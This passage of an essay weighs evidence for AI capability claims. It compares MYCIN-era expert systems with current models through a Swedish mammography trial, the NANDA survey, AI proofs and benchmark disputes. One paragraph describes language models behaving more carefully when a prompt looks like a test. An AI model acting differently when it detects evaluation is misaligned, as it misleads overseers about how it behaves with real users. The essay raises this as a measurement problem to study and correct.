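| Consecutive or random cases | MYCIN's advice equals that of specialists | Yes, with the same number of case readings | A more precise score, and more agreement among evaluators | Never, for MYCIN |
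| Probes outside the scope | MYCIN gives expert advice on infections | Yes, at almost no cost | Confident but inadequate advice on some cases | 1983–84, from McCarthy |
| Trials with intended users | Physicians will accept a program that explains its reasoning | Yes in a clinic, harder on MYCIN's slow computer | Little use of MYCIN | 1984, from its builders' own account |
| Follow-up after release | Systems in routine use bring large returns | Yes, by telephone | About a fifth out of use each year | 1995, from Gill |
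| Public register | European suppliers have 4,400 applications | Cheap to run, but companies had to cooperate | Many small systems and few large ones | Partly in the late 1980s, never in full |

Researchers in some fields now follow up on AI systems after deployment as a normal part of their work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* studied AI in routine use in Germany. Among 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The study did not assign women at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

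Registers have improved less. The European Union's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, and the US Food and Drug Administration lists the AI medical devices it has authorised. But a device can stay on such a list long after hospitals have stopped using it. Neither register would show which systems are still in use, which took Gill years to find out.

### A randomised trial with 106,000 women

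A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening combined several of these practices. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports its main result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in the national screening programme to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, an AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

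These were ordinary women attending screening, and the radiologists were the system's intended users. The researchers had registered the trial publicly and decided in advance that its main outcome would be the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Some of these are cancers the radiologists missed. Public bodies and cancer charities paid for the trial.

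| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12 per cent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, and it narrowly did so. The trial therefore shows that AI support was not appreciably worse by this measure, but it does not show that AI support prevented interval cancers.

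The difference in sensitivity was significant (p = 0.031), but about two-thirds of the gain came from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the number of interval cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the detection rates in this trial as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If the AI group had had the same rate of interval cancers as the control group, 1.76 per 1,000, its sensitivity would still have been 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76), or about 78 per cent. Some of the additional cancers found at screening may have been slow-growing ones that would never have harmed anyone, and only longer follow-up could show how many.

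The benefit to radiologists is clearer. The AI reduced their reading workload by 44 per cent without increasing false alarms, which matters where radiologists are in short supply. A hospital could reasonably adopt the system for that reason alone.

Fixing the analyses in advance also protected the trial from selective reporting. An early safety analysis of 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.052). According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the researchers reported this as evidence that detection had not declined. They later presented the interval cancers as the main result, although the rise in sensitivity was more newsworthy.

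The Swedish trial supports a claim about only one way of working with AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares the trial, which found 29 per cent more cancers, with two other prospective studies. One replaced one of two radiologists with AI and found 4 per cent more. The other, in South Korea, added AI to a single radiologist's reading and found 13.8 per cent more. The review gives an average for the three but advises against using it, because the studies addressed different questions.

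### Private questions, checklists and outside testers

Developers of general-purpose models can use parts of this design without running a trial. Private test questions can partly substitute for new patients. Kirgis and colleagues used unpublished papers this way to test AI research agents, but such a set soon stops being useful because the papers are published and later models train on them.

Checklists help ensure that a test measures the ability it is named after. Bean, Kearns and colleagues included one in their survey of benchmarks. They recommend that developers define the ability they want to measure, choose tasks that represent it, prepare for contamination and justify inferring that ability from the score. Buchanan's statement that MYCIN equalled Stanford's specialists would have failed the last item. Completing a checklist takes a few hours. A careless developer can still tick every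 box, so a checklist helps most when the answers are public and someone else can dispute them.

Before the first run of a benchmark test, a developer could register a protocol listing the exact version of the model, the number of variants it plans to try, the scoring rule and the human baseline. With such a protocol, readers could have seen that a rating came from the best of 27 private variants, or from a version that the public could not download. Developers rarely register protocols for benchmark scores, although doing so would take very little effort.

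Third-party testing separates the people who measure a capability from those who profit from it. The British AI Security Institute and Epoch AI tested Claude Mythos Preview within weeks of Anthropic's announcement. Outside testing can also reveal a false claim, as with Workado's text detector. But an outside tester usually depends on the company for access to an unreleased model, and may hesitate to publish a result that could lead the company to refuse access next time.

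### Costs, delays and disagreements

Some of the remaining questions are too expensive to settle. If the 12 per cent reduction in interval cancers is real, a trial would need about 1.2 million women, eleven times as many as the Swedish trial, to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming it. Most products do not justify a test anywhere near that size. The Wine Advisor did not need a randomised trial, and a company testing a program that sorts its own post can check whether the letters arrive. Expensive tests make sense where a mistake could seriously harm someone who had no part in choosing the system.

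Even modest studies take up experts' time. The MYCIN team waited more than a year for some of the forms in its second study. In the third, it asked fewer questions, provided a simple checklist and finished in less than half that time.

Delay is a bigger problem now than it was for MYCIN, because models change faster. The Swedish trial published its main result almost five years after the first woman entered it, and by then its AI system, Transpara 1.7, had a successor. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 on stored mammograms. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, up from 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers the share was nearly the same, at 44.5 per cent with the new version and 45.0 per cent with the old.

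The MYCIN team long ago recommended rerunning stored cases in this way, which lets a hospital apply part of a trial's evidence to a new version. It works less well for a chatbot, because a new version may give a different first answer, which changes what the user types next. A trial of an older model can still reveal a problem that persists in newer ones, such as users leaving out important symptoms. Researchers can then test the newer model for that problem in a much smaller study.

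Disagreement among experts limits even a well-run test. In breast screening, a tissue sample or a later diagnosis usually shows whether a woman had cancer. There is no comparable check on whether a legal strategy or a research plan was good, and two qualified judges may disagree as often as MYCIN's evaluators did. Testers can at least publish how often their judges agreed and score the judges by the same standard as the system, as Letsinger did with MYCIN's evaluators.

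A language model may behave more carefully in a test than with an ordinary user, because it responds to everything in a prompt, including signs that the prompt comes from a test. Expert systems did not have this problem. MYCIN's rules contained no condition about who was asking, so it gave the same advice in a test as it would have given on a ward. Keeping test questions private does not solve the problem for language models, because a new question can still look like a test. Testers can reduce it by building tests from real requests and comparing the results with records of ordinary use. The companies that run the models hold those records, and users' privacy is a good reason not to publish them, so an outside tester would have to examine them under an agreement with the company.

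## Is the expert-systems bust a guide to claims about AI now?

People often cite the expert-systems bust as a warning about AI today. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. In the 1980s, claims about expert systems went well beyond the tests behind them.
2. Claims about AI now rest on tests with similar weaknesses.
3. Claims about AI now are therefore similarly inflated.
4. Inflated claims end in collapse.
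5. The present boom will therefore end in collapse.

The evidence for the first step is good. Although most of the systems Gill traced had met their objectives, promoters had claimed far more than that. The later steps are harder to defend.

### Senator's version of the comparison

Senator makes the fullest recent comparison between the expert-systems boom and AI now, in a paper for the 2026 conference of the association that hosted the gloomy 1984 panel. He measures the rush into language models by counting papers at the association's conference with "large language model" or its abbreviation in the title. There was one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. The 1980 conference had eight papers with "expert" in the title, but it was far smaller, so the counts do not show that language models take up a larger share of research than expert systems did. Corporate investment in AI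 exceeded $252 billion in 2024, compared with his estimate of about $1 billion for 1985.

Senator also says expert systems disappointed people partly because they often handled only a small part of a professional's work. Diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's time, so even a perfect diagnostic program would have saved few hours. His advice to researchers is good whether or not the present boom ends like the last one. He recommends that they make measured claims, treat a new technique as one component of a larger system, and start from a customer's problem.

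The paper deliberately leaves aside technical disputes, such as whether language models can reason, so it offers little direct evidence that current claims are inflated. Senator does report that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots are failing, one of the few relevant figures in the paper, but he attributes it to a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and does not examine it.

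### Where the 95 per cent came from

The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report by NANDA, an MIT project that develops software for networks of AI agents. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences. The table gives the share of organisations that reached each stage.

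| | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Custom or task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95 per cent figure counts every organisation that did not succeed with a custom tool, including the 80 per cent that, as Wiblin points out, had never piloted one. Of the 20 per cent that had, a quarter succeeded, or 5 per cent of all the organisations. Among organisations that piloted general-purpose models, four in five succeeded.

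Challapally and colleagues made the mistake easy. They describe the 5 per cent variously as a share of organisations, of pilots and of tools. Their summary states that 95 per cent of organisations were getting "zero return", although 40 per cent had successfully implemented a general-purpose model. They discounted general-purpose models because these mainly made individual employees more productive and had little effect on profits.

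A custom tool counted as a success if users or executives had said it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit, so a tool that broke even would count as a failure. But the definition relies on people's impressions, which had misled the programmers in METR's first trial. An appendix defines success differently, as deployment beyond the pilot with measurable indicators.

The sample was also small. If the percentages come from the 52 interviews, 5 per cent is two or three organisations, and only about ten had run a pilot, the same as the number of patients in MYCIN's last test. With three successes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would be about 1 to 16 per cent among all 52 organisations and about 7 to 65 per cent among ten that ran pilots. Challapally and colleagues call their figures only "directionally accurate" and warn that six months may be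 too short to judge a complex system.

These qualifications disappeared as the figure spread. Estrada (2025), writing in Fortune, reported that about 5 per cent of pilot programmes achieved rapid revenue growth, citing 150 interviews, nearly three times the number in the report. Technology shares fell sharply that week. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, thought investors were looking for reasons to sell. He also noted that NANDA might gain from the idea that current AI was failing, because the report recommended the kind of agents NANDA works on. But he saw no sign that this possible benefit had skewed the survey.

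Some of the criticism was careless too. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) complained that the report gave no data for the figure, but the report gives the percentages in the table and omits only the number of organisations behind each one. Wiblin concluded that a quarter of custom applications "rapidly turn a profit", but a success could have been a productivity gain that never showed up in the accounts.

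Other surveys give very different rates because they measure different things. Kahn cites one from 2023 in which 88 per cent of pilots failed to reach production, and another from 2025 in which companies had abandoned 42 per cent. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* surveyed more than 3,200 business and technology leaders. A quarter said their organisation had moved at least 40 per cent of its AI experiments into production, and more than half expected to reach that level within six months.

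Such expectations deserve some suspicion. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 80 per cent of respondents thought AI had made them more productive. But the share who reported that AI had reduced their organisation's workforce was about half the share who had predicted a reduction a year earlier. This is better evidence of inflated forecasts than the 95 per cent figure because it compares what people expected with what they later reported.

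### Programs that learn

The claim that today's tests have similar weaknesses is partly true. A benchmark usually has hundreds of questions, so small samples are less of a problem than they were for MYCIN. Contamination is a greater problem, because today's models are trained on internet text that can include the test questions, while MYCIN's rules were written by hand. The systems differ even more than the tests do, which affects how much a good score in one field implies about others.

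Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* describes how researchers moved from writing rules to learning from data. In the 1970s, a group at IBM under Fred Jelinek began training speech-recognition models on large amounts of text instead of encoding what linguists knew. The group's best source was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending an antitrust case. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe needed all night to process one sentence.

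Researchers later applied this approach in one field after another using neural networks, which learn by adjusting many numerical weights. In 2009, Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students took a few months to match a speech-recognition system that a very large company had worked on for more than a decade. Three years later, Hinton and two students easily won an image-recognition contest against programs with specialised algorithms that others had refined for years. The method had therefore transferred between fields long before chatbots were on sale, whereas expert-systems vendors had only promised that their method would transfer.

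A shell also came with no knowledge, while a language model comes with a great deal of knowledge about law, medicine and programming, but not about how a particular company works. The people Challapally and colleagues interviewed in early 2025 often complained that AI tools did not learn from feedback and needed too much explanation each time. One corporate lawyer found ChatGPT excellent for first drafts but said it repeated mistakes and did not remember clients' preferences. DEC's maintainers could at least correct XCON by changing a rule. Newer models may remember more, but a company still has to supply its own knowledge and keep it current, which was the expensive part of owning an expert system.

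### What a proof establishes

In mathematics, some of the evidence no longer depends on benchmarks or judges. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is as hard as solving a large class of problems with no known fast method. OpenAI also released a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof.

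A month earlier, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Its proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds, known as blowup, under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup without any outside force.

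These results avoid several of the problems with earlier tests. MYCIN's evaluators agreed little more often than chance, but a proof checker returns the same result for everyone. The models could not have memorised the proofs, because none existed. On the Erdős problems, GPT-5 found older solutions. By contrast, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the proof of the conjecture used a completely new construction. One success is also enough to show that AI can solve a famous open problem, however many other attempts failed.

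One success does not show how often AI will be right. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a one in a thousand chance of finding a correct proof, independently of the others. At least one will almost certainly succeed (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is more than 99.99 per cent), and the checker will discard the wrong answers. If a single agent has the same chance of giving correct legal advice, someone who asks it will almost certainly get a wrong answer and have no checker to catch it. Real agents are far more reliable on ordinary questions, but the example shows how a checker can turn rare successes into a dependable result. In the same autumn, every paper in Lee and colleagues' test of AI agents fell short.

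A capability claim about the Navier–Stokes proof should also state the conditions under which the proof was produced. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they used about a century of agent time. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it does affect how much of the approach can be credited to the agents.

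### What $17 billion in revenue establishes

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, about twelve times the figure a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Phillips put all sales of expert systems in 1985 at $74 million, or about $230 million in today's prices, which Anthropic took in roughly every thirty hours that quarter.

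Sales on this scale are strong evidence that customers find the models useful. Many customers pay by the month or by usage, so they can leave quickly if disappointed. A company could spend $60,000 on IntelliCorp's KEE shell before discovering how much work remained.

But revenue combines everything customers do with a model. A company may pay for help with programming and find the same model useless for contracts. The seller's accounts also leave out what the buyer spends checking the answers, so they cannot show the buyer's net benefit. Some customers may be experimenting, as many early buyers of expert-system shells were.

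Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit in the previous one, and blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. The loss was about 3 per cent of revenue, so a small price rise would have covered it if customers had stayed. The loss is therefore weak evidence that customers buy only because the price is far below cost.

### The costs of underclaiming

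A weak test can give a score that is too low rather than too high. For example, the faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct repairs. So a weak test alone is not enough to show that a claim is inflated, and people who correct for hype can correct too much.

Bowman (2021) argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that language-processing researchers were understating what current systems could do. In 2017, two researchers had shown that automatically adding distracting text to a reading test misled programs but not people. The best program's score fell from 81 to 39 out of 100. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered test, yet later papers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems".

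This kind of delay was common. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference, all of which analysed language models. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, from 2018. BERT did slightly worse than chance on one test of common sense, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have analysed with the same methods, scored 96 per cent.

Another source of error was test sets that contain only questions a particular model got wrong. That model will score zero on them however capable it is. Careful people also sometimes disagree with the official answers, and a careful person would score zero on a set containing only the questions where they disagreed.

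Bowman thought underclaiming did practical harm. An employer who uses a program to sort job applications can see whether it is useful. If researchers say the program understands nothing, the employer may also ignore their accurate warning that it is biased. Governments and researchers will also not prepare for abilities they believe AI lacks. Bowman did not excuse hype, which he thought was probably worst in companies' publicity and the media.

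He proposed that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. He proposed no matching rule for successes, because developers try to reproduce successes, but not failures, in the next generation of models, so reports of failure go out of date faster. MYCIN would still recommend only tetracycline for cholera, because nobody changed its rules, but a language model's mistake may be gone within months.

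### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Apple researchers made a much-discussed claim about the limits of AI in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles whose size they could gradually increase. In the Tower of Hanoi, moving n discs from one peg to another takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat, under rules about who may be together without their partner.

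Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Near that size, the models also wrote out less of their reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but acknowledged that puzzles are a narrow slice of reasoning tasks.

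*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. One of its authors credited Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing, but anyone can check the objection. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that N pairs can cross in a boat for k people only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three whenever there were more than three pairs, so puzzles with six or more pairs were impossible, and a model that correctly answered that they were impossible would still have scored zero.

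This was a serious mistake in the test, but it does not explain the collapse, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

The *Comment* also blamed limits on answer length. A solution for 15 discs has 32,767 moves. If each move takes ten tokens (short pieces of text), that is about 328,000 tokens, five times the 64,000 that Shojaee and colleagues allowed. But models began to fail at eight discs, where the 255-move solution would fit easily within the limit.

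Occasional slips could explain the sudden fall in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi. A model that got each move right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would solve five discs in 73 per cent of attempts, eight discs in 8 per cent and ten discs almost never, even though its skill at each move stayed the same. Knowing the method would not prevent these errors, because they would come from carrying it out. Slips explain the failures in River Crossing less well, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong there after about four moves.

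The results are therefore good evidence that reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long, exact procedures. That is a limitation for anyone who needs such a procedure done without a program. Shojaee and colleagues followed most of Bowman's advice by naming the models and testing recent ones. But they underclaimed when they used the word "fundamental", which suggests that the whole approach has a limit they found in only a few models. The proofs of 2026 make that suggestion hard to defend. The *Comment* went too far the other way when it concluded that the question was not whether the models can reason, since that was what people were arguing about.

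### Forecasters who revised and one who did not

The mathematical results changed some people's forecasts. Early in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), published in November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason.

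Two weeks later the researcher Ege Erdil took part in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI would speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for the full automation of work.

A well-known sceptic's change of mind is not itself evidence about what AI can do. Both forecasters knew about the proofs, and they could agree on every theorem and still disagree in their forecasts for 2030. Much depends on whether success in mathematics, where a computer can check an answer, will carry over to work that people judge months later. Patel's forecast requires this to happen soon. Erdil's estimate of 20 per cent is not an underclaim, because it denies nothing that AI has already done, and an early arrival would not refute it outright.

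### Whether inflated claims end in collapse

Senator describes three ways a boom can end, and only one is the collapse that the argument's last premise presents as the normal result of inflated claims. In disillusionment, the technology falls short of expectations, funding dries up and researchers stop using its name. In realism, enthusiasm fades slowly while people learn what the technology is good for. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. He classes expert systems as disillusionment and the internet as explosion. For language models he hopes for realism and considers it far more likely than either extreme, though he does not rule out explosion.

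Investors lost a great deal of money on internet companies around 2000, but the internet still transformed the world. A crash in share prices is therefore poor evidence that people overestimated the technology, though they had clearly overestimated some of the companies.

There are also few past cases to generalise from. Senator counts two AI winters, the first from the mid-1970s to 1980. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* disputes this and describes the 1970s as a time of steady growth for AI research. If that is right, the expert-systems bust is the only clear example. One example is enough to show that inflated claims can end in collapse, but not to estimate how often they do.

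That collapse was itself uneven. *Between the Booms* reports that attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak to a low around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. But universities do not seem to have dropped their AI courses, and in South Korea AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. The four main shell vendors declined over decades. Other companies bought the Carnegie Group in 1998 and Inference in 1999, Teknowledge closed between 2007 and 2010, and IntelliCorp did not sell its assets until 2019.

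A bust today could also come from spending commitments, which expert-systems companies did not face on this scale. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is around 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It therefore needs sales to keep growing quickly, but quarterly growth fell from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. If growth slowed much further, Anthropic could run into serious trouble even if its models did everything it said they could.
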